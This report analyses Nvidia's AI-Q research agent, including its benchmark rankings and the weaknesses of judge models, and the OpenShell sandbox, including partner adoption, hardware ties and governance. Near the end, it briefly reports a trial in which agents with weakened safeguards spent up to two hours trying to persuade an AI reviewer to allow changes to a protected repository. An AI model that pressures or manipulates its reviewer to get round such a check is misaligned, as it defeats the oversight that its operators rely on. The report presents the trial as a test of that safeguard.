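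The test also found a 99.54% correlation between RACE's average scores and the experts' average scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from the averages of only four agents. In the full 2025 results, specialised research agents scored from about 40 to 49, and a fairly crude judge could put systems that far apart in the right order. The result doesn't show that RACE can separate two agents whose scores differ by a fraction of a point, and it doesn't cover the English tasks.

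*VeriTrace* (2026), published in May, reports a score of 55.77 for another research agent that uses open models, 0.18 points below AI-Q's.

Reversing the order of the two reports lowered agreement by less than two percentage points. That effect is small, but still much larger than is desirable in a contest with such narrow margins. A later benchmark, *CompareDR* (2026), has its judges compare reports in both orders and measures how consistent their verdicts are.

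A judge model may also favour text from its own model family. Until May 2026 the RACE judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reference reports came from a Gemini product. If the judge had favoured Gemini text, every other company's agent, including AI-Q, would have been at a disadvantage. But when the organisers switched to a judge from OpenAI, Gemini Deep Research's lead over OpenAI's agent grew slightly, from 1.90 points to 2.14. That is some evidence against a strong family bias.

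Finally, both benchmarks score the finished report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that this doesn't adequately reflect how well an agent searches and reasons. The scores also leave out time and cost, which matter to anyone paying for AI-Q.

### AI-Q's place since the judge changed

AI-Q had also placed first before March. In August 2025, Nvidia announced that it led the benchmark's "LLM with search" category, for language models with a search tool. *Measuring Open-Source Llama Nemotron Models on DeepResearch Bench* (Austin, Biswas and Titericz, 2025) gave its score as 40.52, or about 68% of the reference's marks. Specialised research agents had a separate category, where Gemini's agent had scored 48.88 in June.

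Even the narrower title is uncertain, because Du and colleagues had reported 40.67 in June for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search, slightly more than AI-Q's score. The organisers updated their judging in July, which may have changed the order. Austin and colleagues themselves claim first place among systems with fully open licences.

AI-Q's score rose from 40.52 to 55.95 in seven months, a large improvement that took it from about two thirds of the reference's marks to well above them.

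Its position today is harder to state. Google had announced it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026, so in May the organisers chose OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the new judge. They tested it on 200 reports that experts had scored, and it agreed with the experts on 73% of pairs. Its correlation with their average scores was 89.70%, lower than the old judge's figure in the original test. The organisers rescored the systems from their own paper but told other entrants to resubmit if they wanted to stay on the leaderboard.

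AI-Q wasn't on it by 14 September, according to the copy of the official rankings in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. These were the leaders on the first benchmark, with two older systems for comparison:

| System | Score with GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|
| ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch | 55.99 |
| cellcog-max | 55.78 |
| SPIA DeepResearch | 55.12 |
| WhaleCloud-DocChain_0612 | 54.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.98 |
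| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.84 |

AI-Q is probably absent because Nvidia didn't resubmit it, so its absence doesn't mean that it did badly. Its 55.95 isn't directly comparable with the leader's 55.99, because the scores come from different judges. The four research agents in the original paper all gained between 0.8 and 1.1 points after the judge changed, several times the gap between first and second place. The organisers also changed how they prepare long reports for the judge. The four agents' gains can't be used to work out what AI-Q would score now, since its reports are much stronger than theirs.

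In Meituan's own test with the new judge, its agent scored 55.25. Among the commercial products it also tested, ChatGPT's research agent scored 54.95, Claude's 53.43 and Gemini's 50.21. So by September, a company could get similar benchmark results from several systems, including one available through an ordinary ChatGPT account.

AI-Q was also missing from the official ranking for DeepResearch Bench II. That version used GPT-5.5 to rescore public reports and left out any that existed only as PDFs. OpenAI's agent was first with 43.00, below the 51.35 that Meituan reported for its own agent. A separate leaderboard, Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, has a top score of 56.1%, which is higher than AI-Q's. Mercor uses 130 of the tasks, though, so this comparison isn't exact either. (Two of the original 132 have licences that forbid commercial use, which probably explains the difference.)

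AI-Q was therefore first in March 2026 under the rules at the time. Nvidia can fairly say so, but the claim that AI-Q "ranks first" is no longer justified.

### What Nvidia entered

The system that earned these scores used the specially trained Nemotron and a team of specialist agents, both of which the default version lacks. Biswas and colleagues also credit the optional merging and rewriting steps, but don't say whether they used the same settings for both benchmarks.

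Nvidia keeps the code for the two results in separate branches, but Biswas and colleagues attribute both to one configurable stack. That is reasonable if "stack" means the underlying software that the branches share, though a customer could easily think one installation of AI-Q achieved both scores.

The documentation for the ordinary version includes a way to run the first benchmark. Nvidia provides a configuration that uses Nemotron for the agent and produces reports for the official judge, but it gives no score for that setup, so users have nothing to compare their own results with.

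The difference could be large. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, Meituan describes what happened when it kept the same model and changed only the harness:

| Model and harness | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|
| Older LongCat model, simple search-and-write loop | 47.65 | 33.13 |
| Older LongCat model, full research harness | 53.58 | 48.68 |
| Newer LongCat model, full research harness | 55.25 | 51.35 |

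The new harness added almost 6 points on the first benchmark and more than 15 on the second, while upgrading the model added less than 3 on either. This shows that a score applies to a particular combination of model and harness, so Nvidia's March results can't be carried over to a version with a different research process. We can't use these figures to estimate how much lower the default AI-Q would score, because it has a planner and a researcher and is more capable than Meituan's simple loop.

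Meituan also tested which parts of its harness mattered. With a simpler planning stage, its score on the second benchmark fell from 48.68 to 44.65, but without the final editing stage, it fell only to 48.60. Nvidia could publish the same kind of test for AI-Q to show customers whether the expensive optional steps are worth paying for.

Repeating the March results exactly may no longer be possible. The organisers have kept the old judging code, but it needs Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone who runs the branches with GPT-5.5 will get a score on a different scale. The organisers now ask entrants for their finished reports and a link for reproducing them. A high score shows that those reports are good by the benchmark's standards, but not that another user would get equally good ones.

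### Tuning an agent to the test

Developers can practise on both benchmarks as often as they like, because the organisers publish the tasks and the scoring code, and for DeepResearch Bench II they also publish the checks. Du and colleagues put the cost of judging with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 13 cents per report, or about $13 for all 100 reports. Producing the reports costs more, but a company of Nvidia's size could afford dozens of attempts.

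A team that tries many versions and enters the best one will get a score that is partly luck. Meituan's experiments give an idea of how much. On a sample of tasks from the second benchmark, Meituan scored the same agent with five different amounts and kinds of editing. The scores ranged from 55.15 to 58.38, and more editing didn't always help. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but Meituan also warns that an AI judge can score the same text differently. The version with the highest score would probably score lower on new tasks.

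There is no evidence that Nvidia trained AI-Q on the benchmark's questions, and Biswas and colleagues list neither benchmark among their training sources. But they clearly built the system with this kind of test in mind. They filtered the training examples partly for comprehensiveness and readability, two of the four qualities that RACE scores. In the rewriting step, they instruct a model to replace vague claims with numbers, and many of the checks in DeepResearch Bench II require a specific number.

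Much of this would also help an ordinary reader, who usually prefers a precise figure to a vague one. But the reports that score best on a benchmark aren't always the ones readers want. On the September leaderboard, each of the top seven agents scored lower on readability than on any of the other three qualities. Meituan admits that its reports can be "lengthy, dense, or repetitive". An executive who asked AI-Q for help with a decision might well prefer a two-page answer over the report that would score highest on the benchmark.

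A blind comparison by people would be better evidence of whether customers will like AI-Q's reports. *VeriTrace* includes a small one, in which four annotators with doctoral-level training judged reports on 20 of the benchmark's questions. All four preferred VeriTrace's reports more often than not. Biswas and colleagues report no such comparison for AI-Q. A company could run its own in an afternoon by giving AI-Q's default version 20 questions its staff have already researched, hiding which reports came from AI-Q, and asking them to mark errors as well as preferences.

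## Who uses the toolkit and what Nvidia gains from it

Nvidia has named more than two dozen companies as partners for the toolkit. Some run OpenShell in a product, while others have only promised to work on it. Red Hat, one of the first partners, announced in its March launch statement that it was connecting OpenShell and AI-Q to Red Hat AI, its platform for running models and agents.

A much longer list followed on 1 June, when Nvidia named 19 companies in one press release. This table sorts 12 of them by the wording Nvidia chose:

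| Nvidia's wording | Companies |
|---|---|
| "Using" or "secured" | Cadence, Dassault Systèmes and ServiceNow (OpenShell); CrowdStrike (Nemotron) |
| "Integrating" or "embedding" | Red Hat, SAP and Siemens (OpenShell); Palantir (Nemotron) |
| "Piloting" | Foxconn (NemoClaw, with OpenShell in a factory agent) |
| "Working with", "partnering" or "will integrate" | Synopsys (NemoClaw); Microsoft and Canonical (OpenShell) |

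The other seven, including PhysicsX and nTop, make design and simulation software. Nvidia said they were among the first to build agents with NemoClaw but didn't name their products.

Nvidia linked nine of the 19 companies to OpenShell by name, and two, CrowdStrike and Palantir, only to Nemotron models. The other eight were using NemoClaw, which installs OpenShell, so they probably had it too.

The most concrete example was Cadence, which used OpenShell to confine ChipStack, an agent that designs and checks computer chips. Nvidia was the first customer to let ChipStack check its designs autonomously, so one of the clearest commercial uses of OpenShell in June was in Nvidia's own chip design work.

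### What had shipped by December

| Company | Plan or product | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | OpenShell in OpenShift AI 3.5 | Customers can try it as a Developer Preview |
| Cadence | OpenShell around ChipStack | In use, according to Nvidia |
| ServiceNow | OpenShell around Project Arc, a desktop agent | In use, according to Nvidia |
| SAP | OpenShell in Joule Studio, its software for building business agents | Under way in June |
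| Slack and Gecko Robotics | OpenShell for office automation and for robots | Under way in September |
| CrowdStrike | A link between OpenShell and its Falcon Guardian product | Under way in October |
| Canonical | OpenShell packages for Ubuntu, its version of Linux | Promised in June, with no sign of a release |
| Microsoft | OpenShell on Windows PCs | Announced in June, with no sign of a release |

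The evidence of a release is clearest for Red Hat, but the release is a "Developer Preview," Red Hat's label for early software that it doesn't support in production. Yet Red Hat has also added OpenShell to a platform it develops jointly with Nvidia, and it advertises that update as a way to move from experiments to production faster. A company that wants to run important agents this way should ask Red Hat which parts it will support.

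Nvidia named Cadence, Slack and Gecko Robotics when it released version 0.1.0 in September. Blanco wrote in his summary that all three had already adopted OpenShell, but in the article itself he wrote that they were adopting it for specific uses. The article's wording is safer for Slack and Gecko Robotics.

CrowdStrike had begun connecting Falcon Guardian to OpenShell by 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026). The connection would add an agent's prompts, model calls and actions to CrowdStrike's wider monitoring for attacks. A second link, to Nvidia's hardware monitor Sentry, was only planned and had no delivery date.

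On 1 December, Nvidia listed ten American companies that had "adopted" OpenShell: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. CrowdStrike may have finished its work in the six weeks between the two announcements, or Nvidia may count a company as an adopter before the work is finished. The list does show growing interest, since in June Nvidia had named CrowdStrike and Palantir only in connection with Nemotron.

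Cisco appears in the same announcement for different reasons, neither of which makes it an OpenShell user. It sells one of Nvidia's new servers, and it is one of six security companies that ran their agent-security models up to 20 times faster on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX hardware than on existing systems.

The Microsoft work matters most for ordinary users because it would put OpenShell on Windows PCs. Microsoft is adding basic controls for an agent's identity and isolation to Windows, and OpenShell is meant to add more detailed rules. In June, Nvidia wrote that OpenShell "will intelligently route queries to local models" according to the user's privacy policy and disguise personal information in queries to cloud models. Two days after the March launch, Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, had described both as existing features. Nvidia's use of the future tense is another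 sign that the privacy router couldn't yet do either in June.

### Why Nvidia gives the software away

OpenShell's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying Nvidia. A company can build OpenShell into a closed-source product without publishing its changes. It can also use OpenShell to run agents and models from Nvidia's competitors.

Nvidia makes most of its money from hardware, so it can profit from OpenShell without charging for it. In March, Red Hat wrote that for many companies the main obstacle to adopting AI is trust, "not performance or cost". If that is right, free software that makes agents safer removes a reason not to buy processors. Agents also need a lot of computing power because they call their models often.

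Nvidia can gain even when a customer runs Claude Code with one of Anthropic's models, since AI companies run many of their models on Nvidia processors. It gains less when the model runs on another company's chips, such as Google's.

The skills in the toolkit tie customers to Nvidia's hardware more directly. Many of them teach agents to use CUDA-X, a set of libraries Nvidia wrote for its own processors. If a company's agent plans deliveries with cuOpt, the company has a reason to buy the hardware cuOpt runs on. In December, Nvidia claimed that its skills help agents perform tasks "with 60% more accuracy", and announced the Vera RTX PRO Server to run the tools. It advertised the server as up to 200 times faster with CUDA-X tools than servers with only x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD make. The Nvidia server has graphics processors and the others don't, so the comparison doesn't mean that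 OpenShell runs 200 times faster.

### What works without Nvidia hardware

| Part | Does the user need Nvidia hardware? |
|---|---|
| OpenShell | No. It runs on ordinary Linux machines with x86 or Arm processors |
| Claude Code, Codex and similar agents in OpenShell | No, if they use a model hosted by another company |
| AI-Q | No, if it uses hosted models |
| Nemotron | Not through a hosted service. Users can also run the weights on other hardware with suitable software, but Nvidia tunes the models for its own |
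| CUDA-X skills | Generally yes, to get the advertised speed |
| Sentry | Yes, a BlueField-4 network card |

Nvidia recommends OpenShell for the standard Linux machines that companies use to test code automatically, many of which have no graphics processor. So a company can get the sandbox, network rules and credential protection without buying anything from Nvidia.

The OpenShell Reference Architecture, Nvidia's October design for large installations, is more closely tied to hardware. Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, reported that it includes Vera Rubin, Nvidia's data-centre platform. According to EconoTimes, the BlueField-4 controls are optional and Nvidia plans to release Sentry in early 2027. A company that bought BlueField-4 cards for this purpose in December would therefore have had to wait for Sentry.

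### The speed figures for Vera

Nvidia also wants companies to run their sandboxes on Vera, its server processor. The model runs on graphics processors or similar chips, but the agent's commands, such as compiling code or searching files, mostly run on a general-purpose processor like Vera.

In its October post, Nvidia gave these figures:

| Measure | Result on Vera |
|---|---|
| Starting a sandbox | More than 3 times faster than "a leading x86 CPU" |
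| Completing an agent's loop | 1.8 times faster than the same processor |
| Agent environments running at once | More than 11,000 in one rack |

CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed cloud company that rents out Nvidia processors, measured the two speeds. The figures come from the AI-generated summary at the top of the post, which also contains the claim about quarantining agents within milliseconds. The summary doesn't name the x86 processor or describe the tasks. A buyer needs both details, because x86 processors differ greatly in speed and price. A fair comparison would also include cost and electricity use.

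It's unclear whether CoreWeave ran 11,000 environments or whether someone calculated the number from the hardware. Each Vera processor has 88 cores, each of which runs a stream of instructions, so 125 processors have 11,000 cores. If someone got the figure by assuming one environment per core, it is weak evidence of how well the agents would run.

Faster starts help a company that opens thousands of short-lived sandboxes, for instance to test code, but hardly matter for an agent that starts once and runs for a week.

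The benefit of faster loops depends on how much of its time an agent spends waiting for its model. In the Airlock tests, a 33% increase in local work added 5.7 seconds to an average task of 85.7 seconds, so local work probably took about 17 seconds. A processor that did this work 1.8 times faster would save nearly 8 seconds, or 9% of the task. An agent that spends hours compiling software would gain much more. If CoreWeave's loop already includes waiting for the model, the whole task would run 1.8 times faster, but only for tasks like the ones CoreWeave tested.

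### Shared standard or Nvidia product

Ashley, an analyst at Futurum, which does paid work for technology companies, wrote in March that OpenShell could follow Linux and Kubernetes, which became standards partly because competitors could adopt them without negotiating with a single owner. He also saw a risk that Nvidia would treat OpenShell as a product launch and leave it at the quality of a developer preview. In that case, he wrote, somebody else could copy the code and turn the copy into the standard.

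OpenShell was open source at launch, but Nvidia controlled it. In late March, Ecosyste.ms recorded that the repository had a licence, a contributor guide and a security policy, but no governance file or list of the maintainers who decide which changes to accept. Outsiders could suggest changes but had no published way to gain a say in those decisions.

Other companies have since begun to help with development. Red Hat has assigned engineers to OpenShell and OpenClaw. Nvidia and Google are connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, a Google-led project that pauses idle agents on Kubernetes to free the computing power they were using. Google sells its own AI chips and cloud services, so its involvement is better evidence of a shared standard than the addition of another Nvidia customer would be.

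In November, Barkley wrote that hundreds of organisations had used OpenShell and that the project had received "tens of thousands of contributions". He didn't say what counts as a contribution or how many came from outside Nvidia. Even 20,000 would be about 77 a day since the repository opened in February, so the number probably includes comments and bug reports, not just code changes. The share of accepted changes that came from other companies would be a much better measure of the project's independence from Nvidia.

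The strongest evidence for a shared standard is Nvidia's donation of OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) on 10 November. Barkley's announcement already links to a separate GitHub account for OpenShell, while the October post linked to Nvidia's. But the donation doesn't mean that the foundation vouches for the software. CNCF (2026) describes projects at the Sandbox level as experimental and "not yet widely tested in production". To reach the next level, incubation, a project should have some successful production users and a healthy number of contributors. Joining the foundation also doesn't make a project a standard, since it had 231 projects in November, including OpenShell and the other new arrivals (CNCF, 2026).

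Google's donation of gVisor, its substitute kernel for sandboxes, shows what more independent governance could involve. Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, wrote that people outside Google would within weeks get the power to accept code. In the following months, the project would adopt voting by organisation so that Google couldn't make governance decisions alone. Barkley gave no voting rules or timetable for OpenShell's move to shared governance. Until Nvidia publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether other companies could outvote it.

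Ashley also said that large companies wouldn't trust OpenShell until it had outside security audits and working installations in regulated industries. No audit seems to have been published yet. Blanco describes a trial in which agents with weakened safeguards spent up to two hours trying to persuade an AI reviewer to let them change a protected repository, and failed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Nvidia. EY and some of the other December adopters serve regulated industries, though Nvidia's list doesn't establish that they run OpenShell in those industries.

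Competition could also keep OpenShell from becoming the standard. Ashley wrote that the following twelve months would determine whether cloud companies matched the depth of OpenShell's controls or left this layer to Nvidia. By the end of October, Futurum was reviewing Google's Agent Compute Engine, which has a sandbox that keeps credentials away from the agent. A company that already rents servers from Google may prefer using that sandbox to installing OpenShell. Other companies may therefore copy OpenShell's main idea, enforcing rules outside the agent, without using its code. Nvidia would still benefit if this led companies to run more agents on its processors.

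The project's future also depends on how long Nvidia keeps paying engineers to work on it. Kelly (2026), in *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*, reported that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, two days after the donation. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, called the donation a "last action" in support of open source. Nvidia's December announcement suggests the company hasn't lost interest. If Nvidia did lose interest, Red Hat and the other companies could legally continue developing the code, but they would need enough engineers to replace Nvidia's and fix security flaws quickly.
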